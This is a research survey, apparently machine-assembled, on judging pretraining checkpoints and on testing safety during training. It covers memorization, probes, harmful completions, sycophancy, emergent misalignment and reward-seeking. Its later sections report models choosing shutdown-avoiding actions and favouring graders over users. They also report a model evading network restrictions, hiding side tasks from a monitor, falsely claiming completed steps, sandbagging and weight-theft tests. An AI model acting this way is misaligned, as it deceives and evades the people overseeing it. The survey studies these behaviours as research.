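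The checkpoint scores are also a misleading measure of progress. On pass@16, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens scored lower than the one at 20 billion on both levels, while the two complete runs scored about the same. A developer who followed only the long run might have concluded the model was getting worse at mathematics.

### Short decay runs

Briefly training a copy of such a checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, as in the branches from the LLM-jp run, supplies most of what the checkpoint lacks.

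A model with a single weight $w$ shows roughly how much this can lower the loss. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, with its minimum at zero, and let each gradient contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the weight keeps moving around the minimum, and when $\eta$ is small the average loss from this movement is about

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

This part of the loss is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 90% of it, though a real network is far more complicated.

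The formula also suggests why comparing runs before decay can lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe. Suppose one run has a loss of 2.55, of which 0.15 comes from noise, and another with a lower learning rate has a loss of 2.52, of which 0.10 comes from noise. The second run looks better, but without the noise the first would have the lower loss, 2.40 compared with 2.42.

*ArchSpace* (2026) reports such changes of rank during decay in a sweep of training recipes for the Qwen3.5 architecture. The recipe with the lowest final loss, 2.488, had a peak learning rate of 0.003. Two close alternatives with a peak of 0.002 finished at 2.493 and 2.496. But in a separate comparison of the three, the lowest-loss recipe did not do best on any benchmark, and which alternative did best depended on the task. Decay can therefore correct a ranking by loss without settling which recipe to choose.

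Branching from a single run takes far fewer tokens than training a separate run to each point. Nine branches of 50 billion tokens each, spaced evenly through a run of 5 trillion, would add 9% to its training tokens. Nine separate runs to the same points would take 22.5 trillion tokens. But a branch can be too short. In 2024, Shengding Hu and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate over the last 10% of the tokens was enough for their small models, but that 2.5% was too little.

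A decay run best shows what the base model would score if training stopped at that checkpoint. Decay runs are comparable only when they use the same data mix, and one that starts at 2 trillion tokens can't show what the model would learn from the next 3 trillion.

### Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

A later checkpoint may be a worse starting point than an earlier one, contrary to what all of this assumes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Mitchell Springer and colleagues compared OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the model with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They called this effect catastrophic overtraining.

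They think this happens because longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise to the weights of small models, the ones with more pretraining lost more of their performance. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can damage what the model has learned while teaching it something new. Sun and Dredze's results on OLMo-1B are compatible with this, since the benefit of extra pretraining leveled off well before 2.3 trillion tokens.

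Increased sensitivity would also complicate comparisons that train every checkpoint with the same recipe. A learning rate that suits an early checkpoint might disrupt a later one, making it look worse than it would with a lower rate. Researchers can tune the learning rate for each checkpoint, but then the extra training is no longer identical.

Other experiments had mixed results. Qi and colleagues found that more pretraining mostly stopped helping fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters after 80 billion tokens, and that some scores on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints on a set of conversations. With longer pretraining, loss kept falling on held-out conversations from the same set, but it leveled off or rose slightly on a different set.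 The choice of fine-tuning data also affected the behavior of later checkpoints more than that of earlier ones.

By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen et al., 2026), which studied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles and mathematics, found that checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster in the mathematics experiment. Overtraining may set in only after a certain amount of pretraining, or it may depend on the kind of post-training. The existing experiments vary both and don't settle which explanation is right.

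*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a reply from a team that includes Springer, suggests that developers can reduce the problem. The team tried three ways of steering models towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm: an optimizer designed for this purpose, higher learning rates, and shorter decay. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods improved results after fine-tuning and reduced forgetting by up to 80%. The team also gave an existing OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters a short mid-training phase with that optimizer, which reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was then trained on mathematics.

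Decaying the learning rate from a checkpoint may not reliably forecast how well the model will perform after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a schedule without decay to the best schedule with it. In two settings, the models without decay had higher pretraining loss, by 0.071 and 0.127, and lower average benchmark scores, by 1.7 and 0.8. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 higher than the models with decay.

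This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that checkpoints without decay did worse even after fine-tuning, but the tests differed. Qi and colleagues used mathematics problems that their models could rarely solve, while the later experiments averaged results on conversation, truthfulness and knowledge. Until someone compares the two schedules on the same tasks, a decay run predicts the finished base model better than it predicts the finished assistant.

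### Solution density and the choice of checkpoint

If the latest checkpoint isn't always the best starting point, developers need some way to choose one, and training loss can be an unreliable guide. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes continued pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Among runs with different learning rates, the run with the second-highest final loss had the best benchmark average. That run improved on the original model by only 1.16%, however, so some of the ranking may be noise.

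Benchmark scores can mislead too. *The Magic Correlations* finds that rankings from pretraining vary dramatically in how reliably they survive fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) selects checkpoints with a set of toy tests of generalization. After identical training on mathematics, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because GPQA's main version has only 448 questions and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3 points.

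Another approach looks at the weights around a checkpoint. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola add small random changes to a model's weights and count how many of the altered copies do better on a task. For weights $\theta$, random changes $\varepsilon$ and a required improvement $m$, the solution density is

$$\delta(m) = P\big[\,S(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge S(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Altered copies of a small or insufficiently trained model are so rarely better than the original that only a directed search, such as ordinary training, can find an improved one. Improved copies are much more common for large, well-trained models, but most of them are better at some tasks and worse at others. Gan and Isola used this finding to develop RandOpt, a training method that generates many altered copies, keeps the best and combines their answers. It performed about as well as standard reinforcement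 learning for the same amount of training computation, but each answer takes more computation because several copies have to run.

Testing a checkpoint by its solution density resembles repeated sampling, except that the weights vary instead of the answers. If 1% of the altered copies improve enough, testing 300 copies gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A developer would have to evaluate each copy separately, then retest the ones that seem to improve on new questions, because some will have scored well by luck.

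This result is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that random changes do more damage after longer pretraining, because the average altered copy can get worse while the share of unusually good ones grows. Density measures that share, whereas sensitivity to noise mostly reflects the average.

Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, takes a theoretical approach to measuring a checkpoint's adaptability. The ideal measure is how concentrated good solutions to the later task are near the checkpoint's weights, but a developer can't calculate this without data for that task. Wei shows that, under certain conditions, a similar quantity computed only from pretraining data can be used instead. This would help a developer choose a general starting point, but it can't identify which particular ability a checkpoint is close to acquiring.

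### When fine-tuned scores mislead

A checkpoint that scores well after fine-tuning may still do poorly after the reinforcement learning that usually follows. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter coding model for different numbers of passes. The copies with the highest single-answer scores gained least from reinforcement learning and finished last. Too much fine-tuning had made their answers less varied. The reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question, so a model learns little when its answers are all alike. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the ranking was the same before and after reinforcement learning.

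*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* also reports many cases in which higher scores after fine-tuning did not predict better results after reinforcement learning. According to *TailSFT* (2026), loss on held-out examples and pass@k with a large $k$ predict those results better. Both can detect correct answers that the model can produce but rarely gives on its first attempt.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained checkpoint and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the amount used in the earlier pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal of requests and capability. But they became very different after identical further training, whether it used preferred and dispreferred answers or reinforcement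 learning. Similar refusal rates after fine-tuning therefore don't show that two checkpoints will become equally cautious assistants.

### What a low score can rule out

A low raw score shows that a checkpoint doesn't do a task reliably with the prompt and number of attempts the tester used, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing useful for the task. If the score is still low after learning-rate decay, many sampled answers and fine-tuning on plenty of relevant examples, similar training probably won't give that checkpoint the ability.

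The results still depend on which further training is used. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 6% of a set of school word problems after fine-tuning. When it first went through 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mostly on mathematics, it solved 21% after the same fine-tuning. A developer who had tried only fine-tuning would have greatly underestimated what the checkpoint could become. Similarly, in Shen's chess experiments, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves on hard puzzles that the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen.

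A low score after further training doesn't rule out an ability later in the run either. Qi and colleagues also compared models with 1 and 4 billion parameters after 80 billion tokens of general pretraining, followed by the same mathematics data and fine-tuning. When they took the majority answer from 16 samples, the larger model showed no advantage, scoring 13.2% on mathematics compared with 14.1% for the smaller one. With 160 billion tokens of general pretraining instead, the larger model scored 26.4% and the smaller one scored 14.2%.

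## Experiments on safety during pretraining

Sampling and fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities in a checkpoint as well as useful ones. But much of what people mean by a safe assistant, such as refusing harmful requests, has no direct counterpart in a model that only continues text. Researchers have mostly tested base models for four other things.

| What the test looks for | How researchers test a base model | Why a low score can mislead |
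|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Exam questions on dangerous subjects | The model may not be able to handle the question format yet |
| Memorized private text | The start of a training passage, to see if the model recites the rest | The model may recite it later in the run |
| Harmful completions | The start of a harmful text, to see if the model continues it | The model may write too badly to produce anything harmful |
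| Propensities | A choice between two actions or opinions | A different prompt may give a different result |

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers rely too much on correcting bad behavior after pretraining, when they could study how it develops. They want researchers to learn to predict a trait from early training, then to intervene during the run, and eventually to design training that produces desired traits.

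Tests of hazardous knowledge work like other capability tests. The best known, WMDP, has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so an early checkpoint that answers with a letter may score 25%, the same as guessing, whatever it has learned. A low score is more reassuring if it stays low after further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, although they could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

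### Forecasting what a model will memorize

A language model can reproduce parts of its training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if those parts contain someone's medical details or home address. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from partly trained Pythia models which passages the finished models would reproduce. They wanted to help an engineer who has a small set of sensitive passages stop the run early if the model is going to memorize them.

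The test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and lets it write 32 more, always choosing the most probable token. If $s_i$ are the true tokens and $g_i$ the ones the model writes, the memorization score is

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}[g_i = s_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorized only if the score is 1.

Precision is the share of sequences recited by the checkpoint that the finished model also recites. Recall is the share of sequences recited by the finished model that the checkpoint already recites. The engineer cares more about recall, because a false alarm wastes a cheap partial run, while a miss leads to an expensive finished model that leaks. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model:

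| Share of the run completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 45% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 72% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All the sequences came from the first 16% of the training data, so every checkpoint had already trained on them. For every 1,000 sequences that the finished model recites, the first checkpoint recites only 500, plus about 45 that the finished model doesn't recite. The model began reciting the other 500 later in training, either because it saw more copies of the same text or because it got better at completing them. An engineer therefore can't conclude from an early test that the finished model won't recite a passage.

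Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model in full takes about as much compute as 58% of the larger model's training run. The smaller model's recall in predicting memorization was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the larger model's checkpoint at that point. Biderman, Khan and colleagues nonetheless cite this work as evidence that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models do. An early draft of the 2023 paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error, which may explain some of the confusion.

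More recent work gets useful predictions much earlier. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at how each training update changes the loss on a particular sequence. Let $g$ be the gradient of that loss, averaged over the step, and $u$ a part of the update that training subtracts from the weights. The resulting change in loss is

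$$-\lVert g\rVert \, \lVert u\rVert \cos(g,u)$$

The cosine measures how closely an update aligns with a sequence's gradient. A positive value means the update makes the sequence easier to predict, and a negative value means it pushes the model towards forgetting the sequence. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, updates from memorized sequences aligned unusually well with those sequences' own gradients. For sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text pushed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the model needed the repetition to keep them memorized. This opposing push was much weaker for rare memorized sequences.

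The researchers then trained a simple classifier on 128 sequences, half of which the finished model had memorized. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through the run, the classifier was right on 84.4% of the sequences (108) when it used only the loss, and on 90.6% (116) when it also used the measurements of the updates. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the improvement was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

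These figures overstate how useful the classifier would be in practice, because far fewer than half of all training sequences end up memorized. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 sequences are memorized, and the classifier is wrong about 9.4% of the time on both memorized and unmemorized sequences. It would catch about 91 of the 100 but also wrongly flag about 930 others. An engineer could remove further copies of all the flagged passages from the remaining data, but abandoning a run over them would make little sense. Eichin and colleagues also say that computing their measurements for a whole training set is infeasible, so the method is better suited to checking a short list of sensitive passages.

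As with long answers, all-or-nothing scoring hides earlier progress. By step 10,000, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. Results under the strict definition are also not fully reproducible. Eichin and colleagues could not get the model to recite 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

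### Linear probes for trustworthiness

A linear probe can detect whether a checkpoint carries information relevant to safety even if it can't yet answer questions about that information. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of probes over a whole pretraining run. It used all 360 checkpoints of LLM360's Amber model, with a separate probe for each of the model's 32 layers.

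Each probe learned to separate two kinds of text. One dataset contained true and false answers from TruthfulQA, another contained toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and two others covered privacy and stereotypes. The fifth, meant to represent robustness, contained film-review sentences with and without random changes of capitalization. But a probe that detects odd capital letters doesn't show that the model performs well on such text.

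The probe's accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. So Amber could represent the difference between true and false answers long before the run ended. Yet Hofmann and colleagues found, using the same checkpoints, that Amber's score on TruthfulQA fell during pretraining. A developer who looked only at the probe would have missed that the model was becoming less likely to favor the true answers.

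The representations may still be useful after pretraining. The researchers took the checkpoint halfway through the run and averaged its activations $A$ for desirable and undesirable examples. The difference between the averages is a steering vector $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ of the finished chat model as it wrote:

$$v = \bar{A}_{+} - \bar{A}_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a vector built from other TruthfulQA questions, the chat model's combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 37% to 68%. A vector from the chat model's own activations raised it to 66%. The vector from the checkpoint lowered the MMLU score by three points, and stronger steering in a test on toxicity eventually produced repetitive text or gibberish. The experiment shows that a direction found halfway through pretraining can still affect the finished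 model, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without steering.

### Harmful completions

A base model may respond to a harmful request by writing another request, so its failure to help is weak evidence that it is safe. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrote existing collections of harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the base model to continue. The attack success rate is the share of continuations that are harmful.

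Researchers compared models with 1.7 billion parameters that were pretrained on different data. One was trained on ordinary data, mostly educational web pages. For the other, the researchers scored the risk of web text from 0 to 5 and rewrote texts with intermediate scores to explain the context and dangers. They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request, and into lessons about why such behavior is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. A decoding method called SafeBeam discards possible continuations that the model is likely to follow with the tag.

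Immediately after pretraining, the attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the one trained with safety data. After both went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, their rates were low and similar. After further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, the difference returned, with rates of 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the one with safety data and SafeBeam. In this case, testing the base models predicted the later difference better than testing the instruction-tuned models. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that similar refusal rates after fine-tuning can hide large differences in how models respond to more training.

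The researchers also added the safety data one part at a time and tested each model after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only text with the lowest risk score | 43.8% |
| Low-risk text and rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| Low-risk text, rewritten text and refusals | 25.1% |
| Low-risk text, rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

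Training only on the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model never saw unsafe material and so didn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference may be partly chance, since they don't report repeated pretraining runs, but the steady fall in the remaining rows is harder to attribute to chance.

Maini and colleagues suggest that developers could use completion tests to monitor safety during pretraining, but their own tests start only when pretraining ends. An early checkpoint that writes incoherent text would score as very safe, and the attack success rate could rise later in the run simply because the model's writing improved. To distinguish better writing from a decline in safety, a developer would also need to score the same checkpoints on harmless completions.

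### When to introduce safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size to study timing. Each run lasted 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, then switched to the data with safety interventions. A fourth, labeled 100%, trained on only safe text throughout. The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

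The paper shows the attack success rates in graphs, and the best timing depends on how the model generates its answers.

| Stage of the test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four models after pretraining. This agrees with the earlier result on filtering, although none of the four was trained on unfiltered data without the interventions.

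A later start also means less safety data. The models were trained on 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens of the modified mix. Sam and colleagues point out that more of it didn't always make a model safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But their design can't rule out that an intermediate amount is best, whatever the timing. To separate the effects of amount and timing, they would have to give the models equal amounts of safety data at different points. The spread they report for ordinary sampling comes from five rounds of generating answers, so it doesn't show how much a second pretraining run would differ from the first.

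Introducing the data early didn't reduce general ability. The four models' average scores on seven capability benchmarks were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, from the earliest start to the latest. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the models that started at 0% and 20% scored 12.7% and 10.0%, about twice the scores of the other two. Rewritten text may preserve facts that filtering removes.

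Linear probes gave different results from the completion test. The earlier the interventions began, the more easily a probe could separate safe from harmful text in the last layer, especially when the data included warning tags. With ordinary sampling, however, starting at 0% did not produce the safest base model. SafeBeam worked best when the interventions began early, probably because it relies directly on the model's ability to recognize harmful text.

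### Text about AI and the behavior it teaches

Pretraining data also contains news, research and fiction about AI systems, and a model might learn from these how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on 50 billion. The researchers varied only the text about AI, either filtering it out or adding synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well or badly in a high-stakes situation. The added documents made up about 1% of the data in most of the runs that used them.

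They then told each base model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

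| Treatment of text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% |

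The good examples had a large effect on both sets of questions, so the models had not merely memorized answers to particular situations. The 45% for the unaltered data doesn't show a strong tendency in either direction, because a model that picked randomly would choose the misaligned action half the time.

The filtering result is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that safe-only data made a model worse, because the experiments tested different things. Maini and colleagues filtered harmful text in general and measured harmful completions after fine-tuning, whereas Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI and measured which of two actions the base model chose. Neither experiment tested how the other's kind of filtering would affect its own measure.

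Late data had much more influence on the base model than early data. The versions with documents added at the very end were trained on only 500 million tokens of them, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that had them throughout. A propensity test halfway through a run may therefore mostly reflect recent training data, and a small change in the data mix could alter the result before pretraining ends.

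The researchers then gave the models the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered data. In a comparison of timing, the misaligned rate after post-training was 13.2% with good examples throughout and 15.2% with good examples at the end, so late data no longer had an advantage.

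The base model that had bad examples throughout pretraining made more misaligned choices than the one with unaltered data. After post-training, with only brief instructions in the prompt, it made fewer (27% compared with 35%). A developer who ranked the two base models by their scores would have predicted the wrong order for the assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may make it easier for post-training to target.

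Tice and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, during mid-training. Most models reached their final rate of misaligned choices early in this stage. The model whose data included bad examples throughout training made far fewer misaligned choices after the first 2,000 steps, although the share of bad examples had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this drop. The mid-training data was also the first to contain a high concentration of multiple-choice questions, so some of the early changes may come from learning the format.

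The models with good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks after post-training. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The questions are also far simpler than real situations, because a model only has to choose the better of two described actions. It doesn't have to carry out either action or recognize the choice in the middle of a long task.

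### The dispute over propensities in base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. In a typical prompt, a user describes herself, gives an opinion on a question and asks the assistant to choose an answer. Sycophancy increased with model size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback changed it little. Even models without this training were strongly sycophantic.

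The blogger nostalgebraist found this strange, because a base model has little reason to expect an unknown assistant to agree with every user. In a 2023 reply, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, he ran one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's models. Two of the base models, davinci and davinci-002, gave the answer matching the user's view an average probability of 53.7% and 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

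Perez suggested that the scoring might explain the difference. His team had counted how often the matching answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. If a model gave the matching answer a probability of 55% on every question, it would score 55% by averaging but 100% by Anthropic's method. When nostalgebraist rescored his results with Anthropic's method, they hardly changed. With a wording closer to Anthropic's, his result for davinci rose to 56.7% and his result for davinci-002 fell slightly, to 52.6%. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

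Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic's supposed base models had already received some training to imitate a helpful assistant. An earlier exchange between nostalgebraist and Perez on this point did not explain the discrepancy. The two companies also used different pretraining data, and a model trained on more conversations with agreeable assistants could reasonably predict another one.

More recent work distinguishes between kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model families, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to some sources than others, in the same order as the assistants developed from it. But the base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, while all the post-trained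 models abandoned theirs to some extent. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Deference to claims could come directly from learning to predict text, because later parts of a document usually agree with earlier ones. Giving in to an objection depends more on what kind of speaker the model predicts the assistant to be. This distinction helps explain why researchers disagree, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. Perez's test seems to measure something closer to deference than to giving in, yet nostalgebraist found very little of it. This may be because a stated fact is good evidence about the rest of a document, while one speaker's opinion is weaker evidence of what another speaker will think.

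*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three of the Anthropic tests on open models at each stage of training. Sycophancy was largely present by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often changed it little. This supports Perez and colleagues' finding that preference training plays a small role, but it supports their finding about base models less strongly. The four most sycophantic training datasets were all for supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may cause much of the effect.

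*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks sycophancy across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial presents a moral story and a verdict that the researchers wrote for the assistant. The user then gives an opinion, simply challenges the verdict, or adds a neutral remark. The neutral remark is a control, since a model may change its answer just because the conversation has continued.

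The same paper reports that suggesting an answer in the prompt began to affect OLMo 2 within the first few billion tokens. It also reports that researchers identified directions in the activations of Olmo 3 and Apertus for several character traits, including sycophancy, early in pretraining, and that these directions could still steer the models after post-training. Like the steering vectors from Amber, they show that pretraining creates representations that can influence later behavior, but not that these representations do so by default.

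It therefore makes little sense to call a base model sycophantic or honest without describing the prompt. Tice and colleagues avoid this problem by studying what they call an alignment prior, the range of good and bad actions a base model produces when told to act as a particular character. A developer can measure this prior in a checkpoint, and the experiments with text about AI show that it depends on more than the wording of the question. But each measurement covers only one character in one setting, and post-training may give the model a different character.

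### Traits that develop in later training

Checkpoints from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to compare, because the models can already answer questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They tested 12 open models and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of their training runs.

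Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps and looked for the last one without a statistically significant difference from the secure copy. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by that checkpoint. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs. Some of these checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned, because a real difference can be too small to be statistically significant.

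Early stopping worked less well when the training data was closer to the behavior in the test. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no checkpoint that avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. A developer who saw only the coding results would have had too much confidence in early stopping.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how reward-seeking changed during reinforcement learning. They took checkpoints of o3 from a run without safety training, taught each one that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, and observed which side it favored. Later checkpoints favored the grader more often. Because every checkpoint had been taught about the same conflict, the researchers could look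 for changes in how the model responded to it, as well as in what the model knew.

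## What developers say they test, and at what stage

Højmark and colleagues could follow reward-seeking through o3's training because they had its checkpoints. Most outsiders have to rely on what developers write about their own testing, mainly in system cards, safety policies and posts about training. System cards are long reports on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. Laws are also useful evidence because they set out when a developer has to test.

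Such documents are better evidence of what a developer did than of what it didn't do, because a company may test safety during pretraining without publishing the results. OpenAI, for example, kept its record of pretraining loss private until November 2026. A card with no safety results from pretraining shows only that the developer didn't include any in its public case for the model.

### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

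Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, largely because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results come from "the final snapshot of the model", with safeguards in place. The exceptions include examples of bad behavior by earlier snapshots and tests of a "helpful-only" version. That version has no safeguards, so testing it gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past them.

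Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, so Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use an early version widely. Previously, employees could use a snapshot as soon as "in-training capability and safety evaluations" showed it was ready, so Anthropic was already testing the safety of unfinished models. It is unclear from the word "training" whether any of these evaluations took place during pretraining, but a snapshot that employees can use as a coding assistant has already had a good deal of post-training.

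During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. One used automated conversations to try to provoke bad behavior, and another looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The team also replayed a week of employees' real coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. It refused, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Employees got access on February 24, six weeks before the card came out.

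This is an unusually clear published case of early capability results leading a developer to test a model's safety before the model was finished. But the review missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only when employees started using the model under monitoring. Anthropic says this happened because the worst behavior was rare and tended to occur in long tasks, which its automated tests can't imitate well, and because a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of normal use. It plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on an even earlier snapshot.

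Reinforcement learning provides much more data on rare behavior, because the model attempts a huge number of tasks. Anthropic had an earlier model summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from much of this stage and rate how concerning each summary was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At 0.05%, reviewers would need a random sample of about 6,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attempt.

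Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published two months earlier, reports that Anthropic tested several intermediate snapshots "throughout the training process" to see how capabilities related to catastrophic risk developed. Some snapshots did better on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its final assessment. Many of the published results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

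Taking the highest score from any snapshot is a cautious way to estimate a capability. The equivalent for a tendency would be to report the worst behavior of any snapshot, but Anthropic by default reports the behavior of the final one. That is reasonable for judging how the released model will treat its users, but less reassuring about the earlier snapshots that employees used before the release.

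According to the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic also had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and "two partially-trained snapshots".

These two snapshots were almost certainly from post-training. Anthropic's list of the snapshots it tested includes only models that had gone through broad safety training, helpful-only models, and the release candidate, none of which is a base model. Refusals are also a behavior of assistants, so it would make little sense to look for them in a model that only continues text. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't give the stage in the quoted passage.

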